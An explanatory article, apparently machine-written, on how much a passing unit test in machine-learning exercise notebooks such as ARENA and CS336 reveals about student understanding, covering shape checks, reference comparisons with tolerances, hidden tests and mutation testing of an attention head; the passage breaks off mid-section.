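# What passing automated unit tests shows about student understanding in machine-learning notebooks

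## Exercise notebooks and the inference from a pass to understanding

An exercise notebook is a document in which a learner reads about a subject and writes and runs short pieces of code. Machine-learning courses widely use these notebooks, including courses that train engineers for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A typical notebook splits a large program, such as a small language model, into functions that the learner writes one at a time. After writing each function, the learner runs a test that displays either an error or a success message. The natural inference from a success message is that the learner understands the function. The strength of that inference depends on what the test checks, who wrote the code, and how often people who do not understand the function also pass.

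### What the learner does

A notebook consists of cells. Some cells hold text, formulas and diagrams, and others hold code, usually in Python. The output of each code cell appears beneath it. Learners can run notebooks on their own computers or in a browser, through services such as Google Colab.

The code in these notebooks works mostly on tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list is a one-dimensional tensor, a table is two-dimensional, and a stack of tables is three-dimensional. The shape of a tensor is its length along each dimension. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. If a model uses 768 numbers per token, two texts of four tokens each make a tensor of shape (2, 4, 768). Beginners lose a lot of time on shapes. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI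 safety* (Kaieda, 2026) describes studying such a course alone and getting stuck mostly on shapes and rarely on the mathematics.

A unit test is a short program that runs one function on chosen inputs and checks whether the output meets a stated condition. A unit test for a function that adds two numbers might run it on 2 and 3 and stop with an error unless the answer is 5.

Suppose the exercise is layer normalisation, a small operation that recurs throughout GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that many courses have learners rebuild. The text cell explains the operation. For each token, take its list of numbers x, subtract their mean μ, divide by their standard deviation, then scale and shift the result by numbers g and b that the model learns in training:

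y = g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here σ² is the variance of the list, and ε is a tiny constant, 0.00001 in GPT-2, that prevents division by zero. A code cell below the text contains the function's name, its inputs and an empty body. The learner fills in the body, perhaps four or five lines, and runs the test.

The test can be very simple. One test in *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, a published walkthrough, creates the learner's layer, feeds it random numbers in a given shape, and prints the input and output shapes for the learner to compare. More demanding tests compare the output values with those from a version known to work. The learner can edit the code and rerun the test as often as necessary. Many notebooks also offer a hint and, further down, the reference solution, the course author's own working version of the function.

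In *Transformer Lens*, a programmer describes building a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with little experience of PyTorch, the standard Python library for tensors. Tests that ran each layer and printed its output exposed most of the mistakes. This is good evidence that such tests help a learner repair code, but it doesn't show whether the learner also came to understand the code.

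### ARENA and its origins

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London and a free online curriculum. Its ninth round is scheduled for October and November 2026, with about 30 places. The curriculum has five chapters: neural network fundamentals, transformer interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning, language model evaluation, and alignment science. Going by Kaieda's list, the chapters contain 33 exercise sets. Each set is a notebook or group of notebooks that splits one subject into functions for the learner to write, with explanations, tests and solutions. Anyone can download the exercises and solutions from the same public repository.

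The approach goes back to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran in January and August 2022. According to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed the curriculum. Participants rebuilt well-known networks layer by layer, including GPT-2 and the image-recognition network ResNet, and in several cases loaded the trained model's published weights into their own code. Redwood explained that participants would learn by implementing small things in a carefully planned order, rather than by reading papers or replicating whole ones at once, because small tasks give much faster feedback. It also told applicants that it would rather they understood the material deeply than finished all of it. Most of the first chapter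 of ARENA is based on MLAB's exercises.

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and wrote much of its material, has described how he turns a research paper into exercises. He starts with code that already runs, such as a demonstration notebook, and works through it until he has replicated the core results. As he does so, he writes explanations to himself and organizes the code into short, heavily annotated functions. He then goes through the notebook again from a student's perspective and converts it into exercises, each of which should test one key idea. His notes become the explanatory text, and the places where he got stuck tend to become hints. For a set on superposition (when a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions), he at first removed a few lines from existing blocks of code and left the learner to restore them. Later he noticed that a plotting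 function in the original notebook contained a calculation worth understanding, so he made that calculation a separate exercise.

This method makes good teaching material, but it also limits what a pass can show. By the time a learner opens the notebook, McDougall has chosen the paper, worked out which parts matter, divided the program into functions, and decided each function's inputs and outputs. The learner does much less than McDougall did, though the remaining work may still be the hard part, and McDougall tries to make it the instructive part.

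McDougall advises exercise writers to end each section on a satisfying result, ideally a plot or some output from a language model, "rather than just passing some test". He recommends this because students enjoy it. A plot that matches the published one also indicates that the functions work together, which separate unit tests can leave unchecked.

### Feedback and certification

A learner can use a test to decide whether to move on or look again, and a teacher or employer can use the same test to judge what the learner can do. Education researchers call these formative and summative assessment; plainer names are "feedback" and "certification."

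ARENA's exercise tests are for feedback. ARENA surveyed participants to measure what they had learned in its eighth round, held in May and June 2026, and it assesses applicants with a separate coding test and interviews. Participants also seem to see the exercise tests as a source of feedback, since one of their complaints about the week on evaluating language models was that its exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track.

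Universities set very similar programming tasks for credit. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026), adapted from a Stanford course, has students build a transformer language model and everything needed to train it. *nanoGPT Solutions* (2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, lays out an assignment whose text-generation part awards 90 of 125 points for writing the model's components and 15 for open-ended questions. Many programming courses use an autograder for part of the marking. This software runs tests on submitted work and turns the results into a score. The tests then often provide both feedback and a grade, since students see the results and may be able to resubmit.

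*Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviews 121 papers on these tools, published between 2017 and 2021. Of the papers, 66% dealt only with whether the student's program was correct, and unit testing was the most common way to run and check programs. Fully automated tools made up 81% of the total. The feedback was often limited to which tests passed or failed, the expected output and the program's actual output.

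Messer and colleagues describe assessing correctness as evaluating whether a student "has understood and implemented" the task according to the specification. A unit test examines only the implementation, so understanding has to be inferred, and they observe that automated grading tools have typically struggled to identify students' misunderstandings. Most of the papers they reviewed evaluated the tools by surveying students or by comparing the software's grades and feedback with those of human graders. These evaluations don't establish that the inference is sound, since a human grader who sees only the code has to make it too. Most of the papers also concern object-oriented programming, so they are indirect evidence about notebooks full of tensor operations.

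A pass is not strong evidence of understanding by itself, whether the test is graded or used only for feedback. When a test is used only for feedback, learners have no grade to gain by cheating, but nothing stops them from looking at the solution, and they may have good reasons to do so, such as saving time or reaching a more interesting exercise. A graded course gives students a motive to get the pass by any means, but it also puts obstacles in their way.

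### Four premises

For present purposes, a learner understands a function if they can explain what each part does and why it is there, and can predict what would happen if the input or a line of the code changed. The step from "the test passed" to "this learner has the skills the course is meant to teach" then relies on four premises:

1. The code is correct. It computes what the exercise specified, and would do so on inputs that the test did not try.
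2. The learner produced the code.
3. Producing it required understanding.
4. That understanding reaches the skills the course aims at, such as finding out why a model trains badly or deciding which experiment to run, when there is no test to lean on.

Each premise can fail even when the ones before it hold. A function may return a tensor of the right shape with the wrong values. Correct code may come from a partner, a published solution or an AI system. Most days at the start of the ARENA programme involve pair programming, in which two people work on one piece of code, so even an honest pass is the work of both. The University of Washington's *CSED503 HW4* addresses this problem by requiring students to name their collaborators, including AI tools, and state what each contributed. A learner working alone may also write correct code by translating a formula line by line, or by rearranging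 dimensions until the error goes away, and be unable to explain the result.

The fourth premise is also open to question, because the tasks that are easiest to test are likely to be some distance from the skills that an alignment researcher needs most. Unit tests require functions with fixed names and predictable outputs, and Messer and colleagues note that the effort of writing a full set of tests often leads instructors to design short, well-defined coursework. They describe open-ended projects as "usually nearly impossible" to assess in this way. Choosing an experiment is extremely open-ended work. ARENA's programme ends with a week-long research project, for which no ready-made set of unit tests could exist.

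Small doubts about the premises add up. If each of the four premises had a probability of 0.9, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If a premise is false, the pass no longer supports the conclusion that the learner understands, but this doesn't show that the learner lacks understanding. Someone who copies a solution and then studies it for an hour may understand it better than someone who wrote it in ten minutes.

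### How far a pass should shift a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a learner understands. It is the pass rate among learners who understand divided by the pass rate among learners who do not. The odds that a learner understands after a pass equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

Take an invented case in which half of the learners understand the function, so that the prior probability is 0.5 and the odds are 1 to 1. Of those who understand, 95% pass; the rest slip up somewhere. Of the others, 30% pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, and the probability that a learner who passed understands the function is

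0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.76.

If 90% of the others pass instead, perhaps because the test is lax or the solution is one click away, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.06 and the probability of understanding after a pass drops to 0.51, almost the same as without the test. The same calculation works for a fail, using the proportions who fail instead of the proportions who pass.

| | 30% of the others pass | 90% of the others pass |
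|---|---|---|
| Probability of understanding before the test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a pass | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| After a fail | 0.07 | 0.33 |

In both columns a fail shifts the probability more than a pass does, and a fail is still informative when nearly everyone passes. In a notebook, though, a fail is rarely the final result, because the learner can try again. Suppose that learners without understanding have a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent (a simplification, since people learn from their errors and also repeat them). After three attempts 66% of them have passed, and after ten attempts 97%. Nearly all of those who understand have passed by then too, so a pass within ten attempts raises the probability of understanding only from 0.50 to 0.51. A pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence, but a finished notebook usually shows only that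 the learner passed at some point.

The starting probability that a student understands the material also matters. A bootcamp that selects its participants with a coding test might reasonably start at 0.8. If 90% of the students who don't understand also pass, a pass raises that probability only to 0.81, so almost all of this reassuring figure comes from the selection.

Adding up passes gives less evidence of understanding than it seems to, because the passes are not independent. A learner who copies one answer is likely to copy the next, and the twentieth copied answer adds almost no new information. Twenty independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.75, so the actual increase is smaller.

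The strength of the inference from a pass to understanding therefore depends on how many learners pass without understanding. According to the first three premises, some of these learners write wrong code that the test fails to catch, some submit correct code that is not their own, and some write correct code that they cannot explain. The size of the first group depends on the test.

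## What shape checks, reference comparisons and hidden tests verify

Wrong code can pass when a test doesn't examine the part that is wrong, and tests in machine-learning notebooks vary greatly in how much they examine. A shape check examines only the dimensions of the output array. A reference comparison runs the learner's function and the reference solution on the same input and requires every number in the two outputs to be nearly equal. Instructors can let learners read the code of either kind of test or hide it until grading. Hiding a test changes what learners can do to pass it, and so how much a pass reveals about them, but not which errors the test detects.

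### Shape checks

ARENA's transformer exercise uses the same kind of shape test as *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, which relies on code by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Applied to layer normalisation, the test does roughly this:

```python
layer = LayerNorm(cfg)
x = torch.randn(2, 4, 768)
print(x.shape)
print(layer(x).shape)
```

Here `cfg` holds GPT-2's settings, and the random numbers in `x` stand in for two texts of four tokens each. The code prints both shapes but doesn't compare them, so the learner has to know that layer normalisation leaves the shape unchanged. Adding `assert layer(x).shape == x.shape` would automate the check, since Python's `assert` stops the program with an error when its condition is false.

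Shape errors are common because tensor code often rearranges dimensions. The attention layers of GPT-2, which move information between tokens, split the 768 numbers for each token into 12 groups of 64, one for each parallel "head". For two sequences of four tokens, this changes a tensor's shape from (2, 4, 768) to (2, 4, 12, 64). The code then swaps two dimensions to get (2, 12, 4, 64), computes a score for every pair of tokens, which gives (2, 12, 4, 4), and later undoes the split. Each step depends on the order of the dimensions, and ordinary PyTorch code doesn't name them.

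CS336 (2026), a Stanford course in which students build a language model from scratch, warns that code with many matrix operations gets hard to follow. Its example is the matrix multiplication `Y = D @ A.T`, which doesn't show what shapes D and A may have. The course strongly recommends a notation in which the programmer labels every dimension with a word such as "batch" or "sequence".

PyTorch catches some of these mistakes itself. For example, it raises an error when code tries to multiply a matrix with 768 columns by one with 64 rows. Others produce no error because of broadcasting, in which PyTorch repeats the values of a tensor that has length 1 along some dimension to match the other tensor. A learner who wants four sums but adds a tensor of shape (4, 1) to one of shape (4) gets a table of 16 numbers and no error message, but a shape check exposes the mistake immediately.

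A pass therefore shows that the code runs to the end on an input of this size and that its output has the expected shape, (2, 4, 768). The test does not check the values in the output, so a layer normalisation function that returned its input unchanged would pass.

The shape check rules out more mistakes for some layers and tensor sizes than for others. An embedding layer looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token, so it turns a (2, 4) tensor into a (2, 4, 768) one, and a function that returned its input unchanged would fail the check. It also helps that 2, 4 and 768 are all different, because with four texts of four tokens, a learner who confused texts with tokens would still get the expected shape.

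### Reference comparisons and tolerance

To check values, a test needs something to compare them with, such as the reference solution's output. Requiring an exact match would reject correct code, because computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the last digits. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A layer of GPT-2 adds up hundreds of products for each output value, and a learner's code may well add them in a different order from the reference solution.

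Test writers therefore set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that the comparison accepts as equal. The function `assert_close`, which PyTorch's *torch.testing* documents, accepts a pair of finite numbers if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol · |expected|

Here "actual" is the learner's value and "expected" is the reference value. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance that matters most when the expected value is close to zero. The relative tolerance, rtol, scales the allowance with the size of the expected value, because rounding errors also grow with that size. The test fails if even one element doesn't meet the condition.

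If the test writer sets no tolerances, PyTorch chooses them based on the data type, the format in which the computer stores each number. Formats that store fewer digits get larger tolerances.

| Data type | rtol | atol | Largest accepted difference if the expected value is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000003 |
| float32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.0000126 |
| float16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00201 |
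| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.03201 |
| integers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most course notebooks use float32, PyTorch's standard format. With default settings, a float32 test accepts an error of slightly more than 0.00001 when the expected value is 2, and 0.00014 when it is 100. With bfloat16, a compact format often used to train large models, the same test accepts an error about 2,500 times as large when the expected value is 2.

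By default, `assert_close` also raises an error if the two tensors differ in shape or data type, or if one is on the GPU and the other on the CPU. A reference comparison that uses it therefore includes a shape check. `assert_close` also treats "not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero, as unequal even to itself, so a function that produces such values fails. When the comparison fails, the error message gives the share of mismatched elements and the position of the largest difference, which can help a learner find the mistake. If only the first element in each row is wrong, for example, the mistake is probably in the indexing rather than the formula.

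### ARENA's test of the logit difference

One of ARENA's exercise sets covers indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary" rather than "John". At each position in a text, GPT-2 outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next. Learners write a function that takes the logits at the end of the sentence and subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's. They then use this logit difference to measure how changes inside the model affect its answer.

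ARENA's test of the function is short. With the variable names shortened and some lines merged, it amounts to this, where `f` is the learner's function:

```python
logits = torch.randn(4, 5, 6)
answers = torch.randint(0, 6, (4, 2))

last = logits[:, -1, :]
right, wrong = last.gather(-1, answers).unbind(-1)
expected = right - wrong

assert_close(f(logits, answers, per_prompt=True), expected)
assert_close(f(logits, answers), expected.mean())
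```

The first line makes up logits, without using a language model, for a batch of 4 prompts of 5 tokens each and a vocabulary of 6 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but the subtraction works the same way with 6, and the test runs instantly.

The second line draws two random token numbers between 0 and 5 for each prompt. The first number serves as the right answer and the second as the wrong one.

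The next three lines compute the expected result. `logits[:, -1, :]` keeps only the last position of each prompt, which reduces the shape from (4, 5, 6) to (4, 6). `gather` picks the logits of the two answer tokens out of each row, and `unbind` separates them into a list of four right-answer logits and a list of four wrong-answer logits. Suppose the last position of one prompt has the logits 0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and the right and wrong answer tokens are 3 and 0. Python counts from zero, so the right answer has a logit of 1.5 and the wrong answer has a logit of 0.2, and the expected difference is 1.3.

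The last two lines run the learner's function twice. It should return the four separate differences with `per_prompt=True` and their average without it. If both comparisons succeed, the test prints that all tests have passed.

ARENA's file also contains two commented-out lines that would get the expected values by calling the reference solution. The active lines do the same calculation inside the test. Both versions check the code equally well, but the active one shows a learner who opens the file how to solve the exercise.

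A pass shows that, for one random draw, the function returned four differences and an average that were correct to about one part in a hundred thousand. That is good evidence that it does the right calculation. A function that read the first position instead of the last would almost certainly fail, because random logits are practically never equal. A function that subtracted in the wrong order would pass only if the two answer tokens were the same in all four prompts, which would make every difference zero. The chance of that is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The test sets no random seed (the starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable), so each run uses fresh numbers. However, the sizes are always 4, 5 and 6, so the test can miss some errors.

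McDougall writes in *How ARENA course material gets made* that the exercise set should help people understand what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like, which is much broader than what this test checks. A learner could pass the test without knowing why the last position is the relevant one, or why a researcher would compare two names instead of just looking at the probability of the correct name.

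### Comparison with GPT-2

Even a reference comparison can miss part of a calculation if the layer under test is untrained. Layer normalisation multiplies the normalised values by g and adds b. Before training, every g is 1 and every b is 0, so these two operations change nothing. If a test compared the learner's untrained layer with the author's untrained layer, a learner who had forgotten both operations would still get exactly the expected output.

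Loading GPT-2's trained values into the learner's layer removes this blind spot. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch* does so with a function whose core is roughly as follows:

```python
layer.load_state_dict(gpt2_layer.state_dict(), strict=False)
match = torch.isclose(layer(x), gpt2_layer(x), atol=1e-4, rtol=1e-3)
print(match.float().mean())
```

The first line copies the trained weights from a layer of GPT-2 into the learner's version of that layer. The second runs both layers on the same input `x` and applies the tolerance rule to every pair of output values. The third prints the proportion of pairs that match.

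The input is also realistic. The walkthrough runs GPT-2 on the words "I live in France, and I speak" and saves the intermediate results at every stage. It then tests the model's last layer normalisation on the values that enter that layer in GPT-2. These form a tensor of shape (1, 9, 768), for one text of nine tokens including a start marker, so the function compares 6,912 values. It printed 100.00%, which means that all of them matched, because a single mismatch would have rounded to 99.99%.

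The function's tolerances are much looser than PyTorch's defaults. If the expected value is 2, it accepts a difference of up to 0.0021, about 170 times the default for float32. Most mistakes in a formula cause far larger differences, though a missing ε may not. The function prints a percentage and never raises an error, so the learner has to decide how to interpret a result like 98%.

The setting `strict=False` makes PyTorch skip any weights whose names have no counterpart in the learner's layer. If a learner names the scale `gain` instead of `w`, the name in GPT-2's version, the trained values don't load and correct code fails the comparison. In practice the course has to dictate the names, which leaves the learner one fewer decision to make.

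A full match shows that the learner's layer, given GPT-2's weights, produces the same output as GPT-2's layer on a real sentence. This is stronger evidence than agreement on random numbers, because the test uses the weights and kind of input that the layer would have in use. It also depends less on the course author, because the reference reproduces a published model whose behaviour many other people have examined.

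Once all the layers are in place, the learner can run the whole model and compare its predictions with GPT-2's. After "I live in France, and I speak", GPT-2's top prediction is "French". A faulty model is unlikely to pick the same token out of 50,257 by chance, and a match also indicates that the layers work together. But comparing only the top prediction misses any error too small to change it. These comparisons also all use a model that somebody else has already trained, so they don't show whether the learner's code could train one.

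### Hidden tests

A learner can run a visible reference comparison again and again until it passes. Instructors who grade the work may want to prevent that, and software for notebooks makes it easy. nbgrader, a free tool for setting and marking assignments in Jupyter notebooks, lets the instructor keep solutions, visible tests and hidden tests together in one master copy. nbgrader's *Creating and grading assignments* explains the markers that separate them. A test cell for layer normalisation could look like this:

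```python
y = layer_norm(x)
assert y.shape == x.shape
### BEGIN HIDDEN TESTS
assert_close(y, expected)
### END HIDDEN TESTS
```

When the instructor generates the student version, nbgrader deletes everything between the two markers and replaces the solution with a placeholder. Students see and run only the shape check. After they submit their notebooks, nbgrader puts the deleted lines back into the cell and runs everything. The student gets all the points for the cell if it raises no error, and none otherwise. nbgrader also locks the test cells and reverses any changes students make to them, because a student could otherwise get full marks by deleting the tests.

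As an intermediate option, nbgrader can generate tests from the solution's output and store the expected answers as hashes, scrambled codes that don't reveal the original values. Students can run these tests to find out whether they are right, but they can't read the answers in the test code.

Instructors can check their tests with two commands. One confirms that the master copy passes every test, and the other confirms that the unfilled student version passes none. These checks are weak, because tests that pass a finished solution and fail an empty function can still accept many wrong solutions.

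The example's split between a visible shape test and a hidden value test follows advice in Aalto Scientific Computing's *Autograding*, a guide for instructors at the Finnish university. *Autograding* argues that students need enough visible tests to tell whether their answers are reasonable. A visible shape check also keeps them close to the approach the hidden tests are written for. Without it, a student might lose every point because the output's rows and columns were swapped.

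The guide cites an estimate that an assignment takes a day to write, a week to make suitable for automatic grading, and further weeks to make robust. Some instructors found that they had to give students well-defined gaps to fill between sections of the instructor's code. Students then miss the experience of loading and preparing data and finishing the analysis, and "learn to fill in blanks and no more, no less". Aalto Scientific Computing also warns that nbgrader's standard grading command runs students' code with the instructor's permissions, including access to the instructor's files, and has built its own secure version. An instructor's ability to protect hidden tests therefore depends partly on how the grading system is set up.

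Passing a hidden test shows as much about the code as passing the same test in visible form, but it is stronger evidence about the student. The student had to decide that the values were right without running the test, perhaps by working out a small example by hand. The evidence is stronger still if students can submit only once, because the pass then came on the first attempt. The advantage over a visible test shrinks if students can resubmit without limit and see their score each time.

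Hidden tests are close to useless for feedback because they show learners no results while they are working. Many courses therefore combine local tests with a later submission. In the University of Illinois' *MP06*, an assignment on transformers, students write functions such as one that stops a token from using information about later tokens. They run visible tests on their own computers, then submit the file to Gradescope, an online grading service.

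### Public tests in ARENA and CS336

ARENA publishes both its tests and its solutions, and the learner fills in the body of a function whose name and inputs the notebook supplies. CS336 also publishes its tests, but it leaves much more of the program to the student. The folder for the student's code starts empty, and students organise the program as they like. They may use PyTorch's basic tensor operations, but not its ready-made layers or training algorithms.

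This freedom creates a technical problem, since a test can't call a function if it doesn't know the function's name. CS336 solves it with adapters, short functions with fixed names in a file called `adapters.py`. The tests call the adapters, and the student fills in each adapter so that it calls the student's own code. For RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, a student's adapter could look like this:

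```python
def run_rmsnorm(d_model, eps, weights, in_features):
    layer = MyNorm(d_model, eps)
    layer.scale.data = weights["weight"]
    return layer(in_features)
```

The student chose the names `MyNorm` and `scale`, and the course specified everything in the first line. The staff require adapters to contain only this kind of connection and no substantive logic.

For CS336's *spring2024 assignment1 basics* (2024), an earlier edition, the staff ran their own solution once and saved its weights, inputs and outputs in files. A test loads the saved weights and input, passes them to the adapter, and compares the result with the saved output. The reference solution isn't included, so students can read the test and open the file of expected numbers without seeing the code that computes them.

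The absolute tolerance is 0.000001 for single components and 0.0001 for the complete model, where rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

On 4 April 2024, three days after releasing the assignment, the staff loosened the tolerance for the complete model but did not record a reason in their change log. In the same update, they removed dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training) from the model tests so that results would vary less between platforms.

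Matching a reference shows that a student's code is correct only if the reference is correct. On the day of the release, the CS336 staff had to correct the expected results for one tokenizer exercise because their solution broke ties by a different rule from the one in the instructions. A student who had followed the instructions could have failed the original test.

If the student wrote the code, a pass in CS336 is somewhat stronger evidence of understanding than a pass on the same calculation in ARENA, because the student has decided how to divide up the work inside each component and has connected the saved weights to it. The 2024 attention test supplies separate weights for each head, but the staff ask for code that handles all heads in a single matrix multiplication, so the student has to work out how to stack the weights. The staff still choose the components, and a student who can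 build them may not know which ones a new problem needs. The staff also set written questions. In one, students see a faulty text-decoding function that works on "hello" and must give an input on which it fails.

### Tests for training runs

All the comparisons so far rely on a function always giving the same output for the same input. But a training program starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random order, so two runs of the same correct code end with different models. Fixing the random seed helps on one machine, but a graphics processor on another machine may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can grow because every training step builds on the one before.

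Test writers can remove the randomness, as the CS336 staff did when they left out dropout, or they can test its statistical properties. CS336's 2024 test for the function that selects training examples checks statistical properties. The function should pick random stretches of text from a dataset, along with the same stretches shifted by one token, which the model has to predict. The test uses the numbers 0 to 99 in order as its dataset, so every target must equal the corresponding input plus one. Stretches of 7 tokens have 93 possible starting points. The test draws 32,000 stretches and counts how often each starting point occurs.

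If the choice is uniform, each starting point should occur about 344 times, with a standard deviation of about 18.4. The test accepts counts within five standard deviations, roughly 252 to 436. The staff calculate that correct code passes 99.994% of the time. A pass rules out a function that always starts at the same place or strongly favours some places, but not one with a slight bias.

The outcome of a whole training run is harder to test, because nobody can derive the correct accuracy from a formula. Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, estimate the acceptable range from repeated runs. Their program finds where a notebook loads data, defines a model or calculates a score. It runs the notebook 30 times with different random seeds, records the values, and inserts assertions, statements that raise an error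 if a later run produces a value outside that range.

The range comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

X is the quantity of interest, such as the model's accuracy, μ is its mean and σ its standard deviation. For a confidence level of 0.99, 1/k² has to be 0.01, so k is 10, and the assertion accepts anything within ten standard deviations of the mean. If accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the test would accept everything from 85% to 95%. For a normal distribution, 2.6 standard deviations would be enough, but Yao and colleagues don't assume that the distribution is normal. As a result, the test would still pass if a mistake lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

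Yao and colleagues generated 21,542 of these assertions for 585 notebooks from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. To measure how many errors the assertions catch, they created mutants, which are copies of the notebooks with one deliberate error each in the data or code. At a confidence level of 0.99, the assertions detected an average of 72% of the mutants over repeated runs and almost never failed on unchanged notebooks. At 0.5, they detected 82%, but about 3% of the checks on unchanged notebooks failed. In a course, such false alarms would lead learners to look for errors that aren't there.

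The assertions detected 86% of the errors in the data but only 56% of those in the code. One code error, common among beginners, is forgetting to clear the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, so that they accumulate from step to step. The assertions caught this error 42% of the time, although there were only 19 such mutants. They caught removed layers 35% of the time. Neural networks often train reasonably well despite such errors, so the final score reveals little about them.

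The method also assumes that the original notebook is correct, since the expected values come from running it. For coursework, an instructor could generate the assertions from the solution notebook, which would make them a reference comparison with statistical tolerances. Yao and colleagues designed the tool for developers who want to catch changes that break their own notebooks, and they didn't test it on learners' code.

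## Wrong code that passes and correct code that fails

A pass is evidence of correct code only if the test would have failed on wrong code. Software engineers check this by running the test on mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one deliberate error each, as Yao and colleagues did. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test catches, which was 72% in their study. Anyone writing a notebook exercise can calculate this score too, by making mutants from the reference solution.

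### Four mutants of an attention head

Attention makes a good example because many mistakes in it cause no error message. An attention head works out how much information each token should take from each of the others. It multiplies a token's numbers by three weight matrices to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Token i's score for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the head size d, which is the length of these lists:

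score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix converts the result back to the model's width. Attention in GPT-2 is also causal, meaning a token can't use information from later tokens, because the model has to learn to predict those. A mask enforces this by replacing the scores for later tokens with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

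```python
def head(x, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O):
    q, k, v = x @ W_Q, x @ W_K, x @ W_V
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    future = torch.ones_like(scores).triu(1).bool()
    scores = scores.masked_fill(future, float("-inf"))
    return scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ v @ W_O
```

Each of these mutants changes one thing:

- **No scaling.** The code doesn't divide by √d.
- **Softmax over queries.** The last line has `dim=-2` instead of `dim=-1`, so the weights that each token receives add up to 1, rather than the weights that it assigns.
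- **No mask.** The two lines that build and apply the mask are missing.
- **Swapped axes.** The code swaps the batch and sequence axes of `x` at the start and never swaps them back, so tokens attend to tokens in other texts.

Suppose the model has a width of 8 and a head size of 4, and the tests use random inputs and random weights. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 unless the table gives another value.

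| Test | No scaling | Softmax over queries | No mask | Swapped axes | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 2 texts of 5 tokens | missed | missed | missed | caught | 1/4 |
| Shape, 5 texts of 5 tokens | missed | missed | missed | missed | 0/4 |
| Values at all positions, 2 texts of 5 tokens | caught | caught | caught | caught | 4/4 |
| Values at the last position only | caught | caught | missed | caught | 3/4 |
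| Values at all positions, weights of 0.02, tolerance 0.0001 | missed | caught | caught | caught | 3/4 |
| Change the last token, compare earlier outputs | missed | caught | caught | caught | 3/4 |

The shape checks catch only the swapped axes, which change the output's shape from (2, 5, 8) to (5, 2, 8), and they miss even that mutant when the input is 5 texts of 5 tokens. ML@Berkeley, a student organisation, labels all the tests for the attention code in its transformer homework "simple shape-based tests". A student doing that homework could leave out the mask and still pass tests of this kind.

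A poorly chosen input can hide a mistake in much simpler code. nbgrader's *Autograding resources*, a page of advice for instructors, describes beginners who write `for i in x: y[i] = f(x[i])`, which uses the entries of `x` as if they were positions. The code works if the test input is [0, 1, 2], because each entry equals its position, but it stops with an error on [5, 7]. Similarly, testing the attention head on one-token texts would miss the first three mutants even if the test compared values, because softmax turns any single score into a weight of 1.

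The test in the last row of the table needs no reference solution:

```python
x2 = x.clone()
x2[:, -1] += 1
assert_close(f(x2)[:, :-1], f(x)[:, :-1])
```

Here `f` is the learner's head with its weights filled in. The test changes the last token of each text and requires the outputs for all earlier tokens to stay the same. It catches the missing mask and, less obviously, the softmax over queries. The softmax mutant still has its mask, but it divides each weight by a sum that includes the scores of later tokens, so those tokens can still affect earlier outputs. A test file from Meta's audio library AudioCraft checks causality through gradients instead. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, so in a causal model the gradient of an output with respect to any later token must be zero.

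Three of the tests score 3/4, meaning they catch three of the four mutants, but they don't all miss the same one. The last-position comparison and the changed-token test together catch all four. The score also weights every mutant equally, although learners make some mistakes much more often than others. If half of all wrong submissions lacked the mask, the last-position comparison would pass at least that half, despite its score of 3/4.

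Some changes to the code aren't errors. For example, GPT-2 adds a learned bias to every key. This shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. A learner who forgets the bias gets the same outputs as GPT-2, up to rounding. No test of the outputs can catch the omission, and it shouldn't count as a miss in a mutation score.

### A missing mask at the last position

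The last position is a natural one to compare because it holds the model's prediction for the next word. It is also the only position where the mask has no effect, since every other token comes before it and the last token may attend to all of them.

A three-token example in the University of Illinois' *MP06* shows this. The scores below are from the notebook, and the weights are rounded to two decimal places.

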